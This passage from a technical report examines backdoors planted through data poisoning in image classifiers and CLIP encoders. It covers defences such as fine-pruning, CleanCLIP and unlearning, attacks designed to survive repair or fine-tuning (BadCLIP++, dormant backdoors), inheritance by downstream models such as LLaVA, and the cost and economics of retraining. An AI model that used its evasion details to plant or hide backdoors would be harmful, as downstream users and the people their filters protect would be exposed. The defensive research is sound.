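Repair methods change the model's parameters using a small set of trusted pictures. The simplest method is to fine-tune the model on that set, often with weight decay, which shrinks large parameters. This is meant to make the model forget whatever it doesn't need for those pictures.

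Fine-pruning deletes the filters (the pattern detectors inside the network) that hardly respond to clean pictures, then fine-tunes the model. A filter that responds only to the trigger should be among those deleted. The method fails if the same filters detect both the trigger and ordinary objects.

Neural attention distillation uses two copies of the model. The defender fine-tunes one copy, the teacher, on clean data, then trains the other, the student, to match the teacher's internal representations. If fine-tuning hasn't removed the backdoor from the teacher, the student can inherit it.

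Lukas and Kerschbaum do the opposite and push the repaired model's representations away from the original's. They train on

$$
\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{class}}+\lambda_S\,\mathcal L_{\text{orth}}+\lambda_P\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert_2 .
$$

The first term of the loss keeps the model accurate on the trusted pictures. The second penalises the new model if the directions between its classes resemble those in the old model, and the third keeps the parameters close to their original values. A data poisoner can influence what the model learns but not which parameters encode it, so Lukas and Kerschbaum expect that a nearby set of parameters will be as accurate as the original but lack the backdoor.

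In the comparison, each method ran until clean accuracy had dropped by two percentage points. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded on ImageNet when the defender had about 31,000 trusted pictures, or 2.5% of the training set. In the two adaptive attacks, some poisoned pictures keep their true labels to make them harder to filter out.

| Repair | Patch | Adaptive overlay | Adaptive patch | Warping |
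|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 56% | 75% | 20% |
| Fine-tuning with weight decay | 23% | 3% | 24% | 2% |
| Fine-pruning | 93% | 79% | 99% | 17% |
| Attention distillation | 71% | 36% | 86% | 4% |
| Neural Cleanse repair | 77% | 50% | 33% | 8% |
| Lukas and Kerschbaum | 4% | 5% | 3% | 1% |

Plain fine-tuning did better than the more elaborate fine-pruning and distillation. Some figures are higher after repair than before. Lukas and Kerschbaum don't explain this, but each figure comes from a single run. With 1% of the training set, their own method left the patch backdoor at 20% and the adaptive patch at 48%, but on CIFAR-10, 1% was enough to bring all six attacks below 5%.

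The researchers chose the settings for each repair method by planting a backdoor with a known trigger in their own model, trying many settings, and keeping those that removed it best within the accuracy limit. Any defender can use the same procedure. Without a known trigger, a defender can measure how a repair affects accuracy but not whether it has removed a backdoor.

### CleanCLIP

Those methods were designed for classifiers. In *CleanCLIP*, Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) developed a repair for CLIP. They put 1,500 poisoned image-caption pairs into the 3 million of Conceptual Captions, trained CLIP from scratch with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and then fine-tuned the model on 100,000 clean pairs.

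Fine-tuning with the normal CLIP loss barely affected the backdoor. None of the clean pictures contains the trigger, so nothing in the clean data contradicts the link between the trigger and "banana". CleanCLIP therefore adds a second loss that ignores the pairing and trains each encoder separately, as SafeCLIP does with the pairs it doesn't trust:

$$
\mathcal L_{\text{CleanCLIP}}=\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{CLIP}}+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{separate}}
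$$

The table shows the attack success that remained.

| Further training | Patch | Overlay | Warping | Patch, true captions | Clean accuracy (patch model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 83.6% | 19.1% |
| CLIP loss only | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 70.1% | 18.5% |
| Separate loss only | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.02% | 0.9% | 13.1% |
| Both (CleanCLIP) | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 18.1% |
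| Labelled pictures | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 40.9% |

The separate loss repairs the model, and the CLIP loss keeps pictures matched to their captions. In the poisoned model, adding the trigger moved a picture's embedding by an average distance of 1.62, where 0 means no change. CleanCLIP reduced that to 0.57, close to the 0.4 in a model trained without the trigger.

The last row shows the result of using 50,000 labelled ImageNet pictures to turn the image encoder into an ordinary classifier. This removed the backdoor almost completely, but it suits only a user with one fixed task. The gain in accuracy comes from the labels and requires enough of them. With 5,000 labelled pictures, five per class, the backdoor was still gone, but accuracy was only about 12%, below the zero-shot model's 19%.

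The combined loss worked better for repairing a trained model than for preventing a backdoor during training. When Bansal and colleagues used it while training on the poisoned data, three of the four attacks still succeeded at least 88% of the time.

**Amount and source of clean data.** With 10,000 clean pairs, the patch backdoor still worked 53.0% of the time, and with 50,000 it worked 50.3% of the time. The overlay and warping backdoors took far less data to remove, even though the patch is the crudest trigger. Clean pairs from other datasets also worked, but the results depended on the trigger. The patch backdoor still worked 29.3% of the time with pairs from MSCOCO and 2.5% with pairs from SBU Captions. Both datasets lowered clean accuracy by almost 4 points on average.

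Bansal and colleagues assumed that their copy of Conceptual Captions was clean. Someone repairing a real model would need image-caption pairs they have reason to trust. They could take these from a collection whose maintainers store the pictures, or keep only the pairs that a scan like Huang and colleagues' ranks as least suspicious.

CleanCLIP is less effective on a strong model. Bansal and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP on 500,000 pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, and the backdoor worked 94.6% of the time. Applying CleanCLIP with 250,000 clean pairs reduced that to 17% and lowered zero-shot accuracy from 58.4% to 57%. A 17% success rate is probably still enough for an attacker who can try several pictures. In Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's comparison, CleanCLIP did about as well against digital patches, which still worked 9% to 17% of the time. Attacks that used printed objects as triggers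 still worked 62% to 73% of the time, but those models had a 10% poison rate.

In one of these experiments, the patch succeeded 95.3% of the time with only 75 poisoned pairs in 3 million, far more often than in Carlini and Terzis's experiments. Bansal and colleagues used template captions, as Huang and colleagues did, which supports the idea that the captions explain most of the gap. Because so few poisoned pairs are enough, a filter has to remove nearly all the poison from a dataset of this size.

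### Unlearning the poison

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training examples. It seems well suited to removing the effects of poisoned images, but the defender must first know which images are poisoned.

Bansal and colleagues adapted ABL, which unlearns suspected poison during training, to CLIP. It identified 64.7% of the poisoned images with the patch and 54.3% of those with the overlay, but only 3 of the 1,500 with true captions. Afterwards, the patch backdoor still worked 99.9% of the time, and none of the four backdoors fell below 88%. ABL had missed about 530 poisoned pairs in the patch experiment, and 75 are enough to plant the backdoor, so it isn't surprising that unlearning the others failed to remove it.

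A defender without the training data can try to make the model unlearn the trigger. The Neural Cleanse repair in the table of ImageNet results adds the recovered pattern to trusted pictures, gives them their true labels, and trains the model on them to ignore the pattern. It left the patch backdoor at 77% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the data, it left the same kind of backdoor at 13% but Turner and colleagues' attack at 95%. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that the recovered pattern often differed too much from the real trigger, so the model learned to ignore the wrong pattern. Detection can work with a less accurate match, because it needs only some pattern that behaves oddly.

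These tests show that unlearning fails when the defender has an incomplete list of poisoned images or a poor copy of the trigger. They do not show how well it would work with a complete list, which a maintainer might have after tracing an attack to particular domains.

### More poison is easier to find and harder to remove

Lukas and Kerschbaum argue that most research underestimates defenders because it tests detection and repair separately. Using more poisoned images makes a backdoor stronger and harder to repair, but also easier to detect.

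Their experiments mostly support this. On CIFAR-10, removing a patch backdoor planted with 10 images lowered accuracy by about 1 point, and removing one planted with 2,000 lowered it by nearly 2. On ImageNet, detection rose from 57% with 100 poisoned images to 96% with 4,000. Bansal and colleagues' repair results show the same trend. After CleanCLIP, attack success was 2.4% with 75 poisoned pairs, 3.7% with 300 and 7.7% with 1,500.

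The trade-off isn't strict, though. On CIFAR-10, detection stopped improving once the attack worked nearly every time. It was 80% with 20 poisoned images and 76% with 50. Beyond that point, an attacker could make the backdoor harder to repair without making it easier to find, but repair still worked even against heavy poisoning. With CLIP, Lukas and Kerschbaum could reliably tell that the models had backdoors, but they could not remove most of the backdoors with 1% trusted data and a limit of 2 points of lost accuracy. Removing them completely lowered accuracy by up to 8 points.

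A defender can therefore combine the two:

1. Make a repaired copy of the model, whatever the first impression. On one A100 processor, this took Lukas and Kerschbaum about five hours for CLIP and an hour or less for the smaller models.
2. Search for a pattern that works on the original but not on the copy.
3. If there is none, use the copy. The repair may have removed a backdoor too weak for the test to find.
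4. If there is one, treat the copy as suspect too, since a backdoor strong enough to detect may have survived the repair.

The steps depend on each other, because if the repair changes nothing, there is no difference for the search to find. In the CLIP experiments, the repair presumably weakened the backdoors enough for the comparison to work.

None of the data-poisoning attacks that Lukas and Kerschbaum tried escaped both detection and repair. The closest was their own attack, which teaches the model several separate triggers and uses them together. It still worked at least 35% of the time after repair, but the search detected it easily. A universal backdoor's trigger also combines many squares that the model learns separately, so an incomplete repair might leave enough of them for the backdoor to work. This is only an analogy, but the outlier test also has trouble with universal backdoors,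 so the combined defence may not handle them.

An attacker who controlled the training escaped both detection and repair. Lukas and Kerschbaum confined the backdoor to a small share of the parameters, which kept its success at 75% or more after repair, while detection stayed at 66% or below. The combined defence is therefore much better suited to a model trained on poisoned data by accident than to one from a dishonest supplier.

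### An attack built to survive repair

*BadCLIP++*, from February 2026, is the most serious challenge to these defences. With 0.3% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded 99.99% of the time. According to the abstract, its success rate stayed above 99.90% against nineteen defences, and clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8%. The defences include filters, robust training methods, fine-tuning repairs such as CleanCLIP, and checks on images given to the model in use. If these results are right, none of the published methods tested would help someone who had downloaded the model.

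How much this matters for scraped data depends on whether the attacker can only add poisoned pairs or also controls the training. The paper considers both cases. The backdoor survives later fine-tuning largely because of extra training objectives, which only an attacker who controls the training can add. The 99.90% figure is therefore best read as a warning about models from unknown suppliers. Someone who only posts images could still copy the less conspicuous triggers and captions, which may be enough to get past filters that look for mismatched captions.

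According to the theory behind the attack, fine-tuning on clean data near the poisoned parameters pushes the model in the same direction as the backdoor's own training. That would explain why ordinary fine-tuning doesn't erase the backdoor. The abstract describes the proven result as an upper limit on attack success that doesn't rise. Taken literally, this wouldn't guarantee that the backdoor survives. That would require a lower limit, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the proof. In physical tests, the attack succeeded 65.03% of the time, much less often than on digital pictures but still often enough to be dangerous.

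### How far to trust the published results

Nearly every paper that proposes a defence reports that it works. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviews the testing in 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Over 73% of the papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet. Just 58% considered an attacker who knew about the defence. Most relied on old attacks with false labels and visible patches. About 5% reported how long the defence takes, and most didn't discuss its effect on a model without a backdoor.

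Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with about 15 defences and five attacks. On ImageNet, only one defence, Metasift, removed the backdoors and kept the model useful. Metasift picks out a clean part of the training data before training, so it can't help someone who has only the model. It also did badly on CIFAR-100, where accuracy was 12.6% even when the training data wasn't poisoned. Neural attention distillation, one of the better methods on CIFAR-100, severely damaged accuracy on ImageNet.

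Repairing a model that has no backdoor can also lower its accuracy. On clean CIFAR-100 data, accuracy was 82.4% under the defence that reduced it least, 39.6% under a repair method called I-BAU, and 3.6% under another. Across ten runs of one experiment, how often the attack still worked varied widely for more than half of the defences. A single successful run, such as each entry in Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair table, is therefore weak evidence.

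Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors found patch backdoors in several kinds of network but missed Narcissus, a clean-label attack. They worked slightly better on ResNet-18, the network researchers most often use to develop detectors.

The review may be too harsh on some methods, because Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings on every dataset. However, when Lukas and Kerschbaum tuned attention distillation for ImageNet and stopped it before it did much damage to accuracy, it still left the patch backdoor at 71%. So tuning can avoid the damage without making the repair work. The review is also too lenient, because its lowest poison rate was 0.5%, fifty times the rate at which Carlini and Terzis backdoored CLIP, so it barely tests how well detectors find sparse poison.

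There is even less evidence on repairing CLIP models. The review covers classifiers, CleanCLIP's main tests used models with 19% accuracy, and Lukas and Kerschbaum planted their CLIP backdoors by fine-tuning. Published success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well a repair will work on a large encoder trained on hundreds of millions of pairs. A defender can get a better estimate by planting a few known backdoors of different kinds in copies of the model, applying the intended test and repair, and counting how many backdoors remain.

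## Reuse, the cost of retraining and the choice after a backdoor is found

A defender who can't repair a backdoored encoder, or can't tell whether a repair worked, can train a new one on cleaner data. Whether that is worth the money depends largely on how many people the old encoder can still harm. Most of these people use it indirectly, through a classifier, search tool or chatbot that somebody else built on it.

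### What later users inherit

A linear probe leaves the published encoder unchanged, so the trigger still moves a picture's embedding to the same place. The label the probe assigns there depends on its classes. If "banana" is one of them, a banana backdoor will probably work as the attacker intended. If all the classes are traffic signs, the signs with the trigger may still cluster together and get the same wrong label, although the attacker can't easily choose which.

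A model built on a backdoored one doesn't always inherit the backdoor, however. In some of Carlini and Terzis's models, the trigger fooled the zero-shot classifier but not a linear probe, so whether a backdoor works can depend on how someone uses the downloaded model.

An attacker who trains the encoder can make classifiers built on it inherit the backdoor more reliably. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2022) describes an encoder trained to give pictures with the trigger almost the same embedding as a reference picture of the target class. Classifiers then trained on this encoder with clean data inherited the backdoor.

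Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, and many users count on it to remove any flaws. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues measured how often it does. They planted several backdoors in a vision transformer using ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on five other datasets of clean pictures. They used LoRA, which saves compute by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of additional ones. The table shows attack success.

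| Clean dataset used for fine-tuning | Patch, before | Patch, after | Overlay, after | Dormant backdoor, before | Dormant backdoor, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 91.2% | 4.5% | 28.7% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Flowers102 | 99.5% | 20.6% | 32.9% | 0.1% | 99.2% |
| Food101 | 99.8% | 40.2% | 44.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% |
| OxfordPets | 99.4% | 57.0% | 86.2% | 0.1% | 99.6% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 97.9% | 63.6% | 64.6% | 0.2% | 99.7% |

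Clean fine-tuning almost removed the ordinary patch backdoor in one case and left it working nearly two-thirds of the time in another. Someone fine-tuning a suspect encoder has no good way to predict which result they will get.

The last two columns describe a backdoor that fine-tuning switches on. While training the encoder, the attacker simulates the first steps of someone else's fine-tuning and adjusts the parameters so that the trigger works only after such steps. Before fine-tuning, the encoder behaves almost exactly like a clean one, so testing it at download reveals very little. After fine-tuning, the trigger works on nearly every image.

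A backdoor can survive LoRA fairly easily, because LoRA leaves the original parameters in place. It is less likely to survive retraining of the whole encoder. Latent Backdoor, an attack from 2019, puts an incomplete backdoor into the layers that users normally freeze, and the user's own training completes it. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack's success rate drops from 99% to 0% if the user retrains every layer.

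Jin and colleagues then built an attack meant to survive full fine-tuning. The attacker trains the encoder on the user's likely task and the backdoor together, then trains it further to suppress the backdoor before releasing it. In a ResNet-50, the trigger worked on 0.01% of satellite pictures at release and on 87% after clean fine-tuning. With CLIP, when the attacker and the user had different collections of aerial photographs, it worked on 61%. The rate was 49% when counting only pictures whose answer the trigger changed, which excludes those that already showed the target class or that the model would have misread anyway.

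For this attack to work, the attacker must guess roughly what the user will do. With an encoder prepared for photographs of house numbers, the attack succeeded 45% of the time on that task, but only 0.04% of the time when the user fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits. Li and colleagues claim that their attack needs no such guess. Nobody seems to have compared the two attacks directly. The results in the table come from LoRA, so it is unclear whether the dormant backdoor would work as well after full fine-tuning.

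Standard defenses did poorly against the hidden backdoor. Neural Cleanse flagged one of five fine-tuned models and identified the wrong classes, and DECREE flagged none. When the encoder was fine-pruned before the user fine-tuned it, the trigger still worked 60% of the time. But CLIP-Inspector, a newer detector made for CLIP, flagged all five CLIP models and cut attack success to about 2%.

Someone who only posts pictures on the web can't perform the step that hides these backdoors, so the patch and overlay columns are a better guide to which backdoors survive from scraped data. Still, the hidden backdoors are a good reason to repeat any test after fine-tuning rather than rely on the one done at download.

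### Encoders inside other models

Many models that answer questions about pictures contain a CLIP-style encoder, which Huang and colleagues give as one reason to worry about CLIP's training data. LLaVA, a widely copied design from 2023, uses OpenAI's CLIP image encoder. Its developers froze the encoder and trained a small connecting layer that turns its output into something a language model can process. The language model never receives the picture itself, so if a trigger makes the encoder represent a bus as a banana, the language model has little other information about what the picture shows.

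LLaVA may inherit a backdoor less strongly than a linear probe does, though. It uses the encoder's separate outputs for different parts of the picture, taken from just before the last layer, while the CLIP experiments measured backdoors on the single embedding for the whole picture. A trigger could dominate that embedding and still leave most of the separate outputs intact.

Old encoders also stay in circulation for a long time. Jin and colleagues published their study in November 2026, and one of their starting models was a version of OpenAI's 2021 CLIP encoder. According to its file name, someone had fine-tuned the original on a version of ImageNet with about 12,000 classes, then again on the usual 1,000. The result was published under a new name, so a warning about the original would not automatically reach people who downloaded the later version. This example comes from research, where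 old models serve as standard points of comparison, and companies may replace theirs sooner.

Reusing a public encoder also saves researchers the energy of training their own, as *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) points out. The paper's largest training run used about 80 megawatt-hours of electricity, so each researcher who reuses that model instead of training a similar one saves about that much.

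### The price of a training run

Repeating a training run costs roughly its GPU-hours multiplied by the hourly rent. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* lists median advertised prices for November 2026 of $0.99 an hour for a V100 (the Nvidia chip that OpenAI used for CLIP), $1.94 for the newer A100 and $3.92 for the H100. The last column of the table applies these prices to published training times.

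| Model | Training data | GPU-hours | Chip | Cost at November 2026 rents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis's CLIP | Conceptual Captions, 3 million pairs | about 100 | V100 | $100 |
| Carlini and Terzis's CLIP | YFCC, 15 million pairs | about 600 | V100 | $600 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 400 million pairs | 73,728 | V100 | $73,000 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, shorter run | LAION-400M | 46,735 | A100 | $91,000 |
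| OpenCLIP ViT-L/14, longer run | LAION-2B | 122,509 | A100 | $238,000 |
| DINOv3, 7 billion parameters | Images without captions | 61,440 | H100 | $241,000 |
| OpenAI's CLIP, largest ResNet | 400 million pairs | 255,744 | V100 | $253,000 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 229,665 | A100 | $446,000 |
| MetaCLIP ViT-G | Captioned web images | 368,640 | A100 | $715,000 |

The GPU hours for OpenAI's models are calculated from the training times that Radford and colleagues report, which are 12 days on 256 V100s for the vision transformer and 18 days on 592 V100s for the ResNet. Cherti and colleagues list the hours for OpenCLIP, and *DINOv3* (2025) lists them for DINOv3 and MetaCLIP.

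The shorter OpenCLIP run is the closest to a repeat of OpenAI's. It used the same kind of encoder and about 13 billion training examples, counting repeats, or roughly 32 passes through 400 million pairs. The longer run used 34 billion examples and reached 75.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.1% for the shorter run. A trainer replacing a backdoored model could therefore save well over half the money by accepting an encoder 2 points less accurate.

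These prices are approximate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October 2026 buyers were paying $2.74 an hour for an H100 on one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the DINOv3 run would cost $168,000. The V100 prices are also a little artificial, because Sarı describes the oldest chips as available mostly from small providers, few of which could supply 256 connected V100s for a single job.

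The table leaves out staff, storage, the download and any failed attempts. Failed attempts and experiments can use far more compute than the final run. For CAPI, another image encoder trained without captions, the final run took 5,763 A100-hours, but *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025) puts the whole project at 3.75 million A100-hours, about 650 times as many. The DINOv3 project used roughly 9 million GPU-hours, nearly 150 times as many as its final run.

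A team that retrains a known model already has a recipe that works, so it should pay close to the price in the table. People who say large models are too expensive to retrain may be thinking of the whole project's cost. For CAPI, the final run alone would cost about $11,000 and the project over $7 million. A replacement would probably cost well above the price of the final run, though, because a careful trainer needs a second full run to filter the data with a model that has learned the backdoor.

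### When retraining pays

Retraining is worth it if the losses it prevents exceed the cost of training plus the cost of switching. For $N$ users who each expect to lose $\ell$ a year to the backdoor, who would keep using the old model for $T$ more years, and who each pay $s$ to switch, the condition is

$$
N(\ell T-s)>C ,
$$

where $C$ is the cost of training the new model. The rule assumes that the new model has no backdoor and that everyone switches immediately.

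Switching models costs money because a new training run produces different embeddings, even with the same recipe. A company that has stored embeddings for ten million product photographs would have to recompute them all, retrain its classifiers and reset its thresholds.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an encoder has 1,000 users. Each expects to lose $500 a year by using the old model, would otherwise keep it for two years, and would pay $300 to switch. Switching then saves each user $1,000 in losses, less the $300, for a total gain of $700,000 before training costs. Together, the users should be willing to pay for any training run that costs less than that. A new ViT-H/14 at $446,000 would leave them $254,000 better off.

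Yet perhaps nobody will pay to retrain the model. No user would sensibly contribute more than $700, so at least 637 of the 1,000 users would have to contribute. Each would rather wait for the others to pay, because everybody can download the new model once someone releases it. The organisation that released the old model could pay, but if it gives its models away, it collects none of the $700,000. This is a public-goods problem, and it could leave a backdoored model in use even when replacing it would make everybody better off.

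The outcome changes if one user is much larger than the rest. A company that expected to lose $300,000 a year could pay for the whole run itself. The other 999 users would benefit if it released the new model, but it might prefer to keep the model private.

Expected loss, $\ell$, is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. It is the chance that someone uses the backdoor against a particular user, multiplied by the damage. In 2021, Carlini and Terzis knew of no security-critical system that relied on a CLIP-style classifier, which would have made $\ell$ close to zero for nearly everyone. Since then, Stable Diffusion's safety filter and other tools have come to depend on CLIP. A hobbyist who sorts holiday photographs still has almost nothing to lose, but a company that uses CLIP to block illegal pictures could lose a great deal.

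In the invented example, a user who expected to lose less than $150 a year would not switch even if the new model were free, because the saving over two years would be less than the $300 cost of switching. If most users are like the hobbyist, leaving the backdoor alone could be reasonable for them. It may also harm other people, such as the victims of pictures that a filter fails to block, whose losses don't appear in any user's calculation.

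### Getting clean data for the new run

Retraining removes a backdoor only if the new dataset is cleaner than the old one. In the simplest case, the trainer kept the original pictures and knows which web addresses the attacker controlled. The trainer can then delete the pictures from those addresses and retrain the same way on the rest, and the new model should be about as accurate as the old one.

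A trainer who kept only the list has to download the pictures again. More domains will have expired since the first download, and an attacker can buy enough of them to poison the dataset for as little as $60. Downloading again could therefore remove one backdoor and introduce another, unless the trainer checks hashes and accepts a smaller dataset.

Someone who only downloaded the finished model usually has neither the training images nor the list of them. They could train on a different dataset, but that would produce a new model with different strengths and weaknesses, and possibly its own backdoor.

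### Repair, withdrawal or a warning

The releaser has cheaper options than retraining. It can publish a repaired copy, withdraw the model and point users to another one, or leave it online with a warning. The rule above extends to all of them. If a share $a$ of users acts, and acting prevents a share $q$ of each one's losses, the net gain is

$$
Na(q\,\ell T-s)-C .
$$

The next table applies this to the same 1,000 users. The $446,000 training cost is for a new ViT-H/14. CleanCLIP cut the attack's success rate on a poisoned version of OpenAI's CLIP from 94.6% to 17%, and the repair rows use the 17% figure. Everything else is invented, including the assumption that users could switch to a repaired copy for $100 because its embeddings have changed less.

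| Response | Users who act | Losses prevented | Cost to each user | Cost to the releaser | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | all | 100% | $300 | $446,000 | $254,000 |
| Retrain | half | 100% | $300 | $446,000 | −$96,000 |
| Repair, attacker has one try | all | 82% | $100 | $5,000 | $715,000 |
| Repair, attacker has five tries | all | 39% | $100 | $5,000 | $289,000 |
| Repair, attacker has ten tries | all | 16% | $100 | $5,000 | $50,000 |
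| Withdraw, with a clean substitute available | half | 100% | $300 | almost nothing | $350,000 |
| Warn | one in five | 100% | $300 | almost nothing | $140,000 |

The value of the repair depends on how often the attacker can try. If attempts are independent, a trigger that works on 17% of pictures has a 61% chance ($1-0.83^5$) of fooling the model at least once in five attempts. Real attempts are probably not independent, since the trigger works better on some pictures than on others, but the attacker can learn which ones work. Someone uploading pictures to a website can easily make five attempts, or fifty, while a person trying to get past a camera at a locked door may have only one. Repair is therefore a much better choice for the door than for the website.

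The comparison also assumes that the releaser knows how well the repair worked, which it can't measure if the trigger is unknown.

Retraining loses its advantage quickly if users are slow to switch. At the same training cost, about 64% of users have to adopt the new model before it pays for itself. The releasers can't force anyone to switch, because the old file works offline and doesn't notify them when somebody loads it.

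Withdrawal does well in the table because it needs no training, but only if a clean substitute exists and half the users find out. It can also make the problem harder to manage. People who already have the file keep it, other sites may host copies without the warning, and researchers who want to study the backdoor lose the official version. A releaser could avoid some of this by removing the download link but keeping the model's page online with an explanation.

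A warning alone costs almost nothing and gives the most exposed users the information they need, but attackers can also learn from it which model to target. Users can't screen for the trigger unless the warning describes it, and then anyone can use it. If a repaired copy or a substitute is nearly ready, the releaser has good reason to withhold the full details until users can download it.

### What happened after LAION-5B

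In December 2023, LAION took LAION-5B offline after the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the dataset included links to suspected child abuse material. This is the best-known case of a fault in a large image dataset, although it did not involve a backdoor. By the time LAION withdrew the dataset, developers had already trained many models on it. Schuhmann and colleagues had published CLIP models trained on parts of it, Cherti and colleagues had trained larger ones, and Stable Diffusion was in wide use.

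Withdrawing the dataset made it harder to train new models on it but did not remove existing models from circulation. OpenCLIP's encoders trained on LAION-2B remained available for download. Runway, which had released version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion, removed its copy from Hugging Face in August 2024, but other people had already posted copies.

LAION released the cleaned list, Re-LAION-5B, in the same month. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) reports new CLIP-style models trained on part of it. Those runs took at least 242,000 A100-hours, slightly more than training the original ViT-H/14 took, and would cost about $470,000 at current rental prices. The researchers wanted to compare training methods and datasets at many sizes, not to replace the older encoders. Since a research group found enough computing time to train on the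 cleaned data, cost alone can't explain why the old models stayed in use.

The case only partly tests whether a backdoored model would stay in use. The links LAION removed were a tiny part of the dataset, and removing them would hardly change how an encoder classifies ordinary pictures. Users had legal and moral reasons to want a replacement but little practical need for one. A backdoor that an attacker could use against them would give them a stronger reason to switch.

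The birthday-cake backdoor is a more relevant example, although it is probably accidental. Huang and colleagues found signs of it in a public model. Training a similar model takes about 400 A100-hours, which costs less than $800 at current rental prices. Huang and colleagues do not report that anyone had withdrawn or retrained the public model.

If a model isn't replaced even when retraining it would cost about as much as a laptop, the cost of training is a poor explanation for why it stays in use. Based on the formula, a simpler explanation may be that hardly anybody could lose money from this backdoor, since its trigger makes pictures match a caption about a birthday cake. With $\ell$ near zero, even a free replacement would not be worth the trouble of switching. Neither this case nor LAION-5B shows what people would do about a backdoor that was both deliberate and dangerous, and there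 seems to be no public case of one in a web-trained CLIP model.

### Cheaper training and shorter lives

A reasonable objection is that the problem will go away without intervention. If computing gets cheaper every year, retraining will soon cost very little, and if better encoders appear every few months, users will abandon a backdoored one before it does much harm.

Chip rents don't support the first part very well, and a team that postpones retraining in the hope of cheaper chips may not get them. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows the price of an H100 falling from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025, then staying at about $2.80 until March 2026. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had gone up 35% since January 2026 and that even the six-year-old A100 cost more than at the start of the year, according to Asianet Newsable's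 *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The newest chips became cheaper again in November. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reported that the hourly price of Nvidia's B200 fell 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, and one executive described drops of 30% to 40% in long-term contracts.

Better training methods have lowered the cost much more. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023) describes CLIPA, a method that does most of the training on shortened inputs and finishes on full-resolution images. The paper reports that a ViT-H/14 trained this way on LAION-2B performed about as well as OpenCLIP's but took roughly one-fifteenth of the computation to train.

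The amount of money saved depends on the estimate of GPU time for the original run. The CLIPA paper puts the OpenCLIP run at about 5,600 GPU-days, or 134,400 hours, while Cherti and colleagues list 229,665 hours for the same model. One-fifteenth of those figures would cost $17,000 or $30,000 on rented A100s, far below $446,000. Even at $30,000, a university department could afford the run alone. If users funded it instead, only 43 of the 1,000 hypothetical users would have to contribute their full $700, and the run would pay for itself if 43 of them switched.

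The claim that large encoders are too expensive to retrain was always somewhat exaggerated for organisations the size of OpenAI or Google, and much smaller organisations can now afford to retrain a model like ViT-H/14. The claim still holds for small companies and individual researchers, and for the largest encoders. Switching to a retrained model has not become easier in the same way, because every user still has to replace stored embeddings and check that their own product works.

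Frequent releases shorten $T$, the time people would keep using the old model. This reduces both the harm from a backdoor and the benefit of replacing the model early. In the invented example, a user who expects to move to a better encoder within seven months has no reason to pay $300 to switch sooner. In that case, the releaser should focus on the warning.

But new releases don't necessarily displace old ones, as the continued use of OpenAI's CLIP suggests. An old encoder can also affect its successors, for example when someone uses it to filter the next dataset. The users who stay longest are probably those who have built the most on top of the model, and switching would be hardest for them. So even if most users move on quickly enough to keep the average life short, some could keep a backdoored encoder for many years.

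### Who is legally responsible

European law puts the main duty on the company that sells the finished product. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in medical devices, border control and hiring, to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lives. The article also requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control attempts to manipulate a system's training data (data poisoning) or the pre-trained parts used to build it (model poisoning).

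This duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on a downloaded encoder is responsible for the tool's security, even though somebody else trained the encoder and the company never saw the training pictures. The person who uploaded the encoder is usually not the tool's provider. The Act also requires suppliers of parts to give the provider the information it needs, but exempts most of those who publish parts under free and open-source licences.

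The Act requires a provider who has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules to take the necessary corrective action immediately, which can mean fixing the system, withdrawing it, disabling it or recalling it. Publishing a warning and leaving the product on sale would probably not be enough. But the provider could comply by replacing the encoder, so the rule doesn't require anyone to retrain the original model.

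None of this applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the change had taken effect.

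The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and allows people injured by a defective product to claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving negligence. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially, so a volunteer group that releases an encoder would generally not be liable under it, but a manufacturer that builds the same encoder into a commercial product can be.

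These laws move part of the loss from the people a product harms to the company that sells it. This raises the company's $\ell$ in the earlier example and gives it more reason to test the encoder, replace it or help pay for a new one. The organisation that trained the encoder and gave it away still has little financial reason to retrain it.
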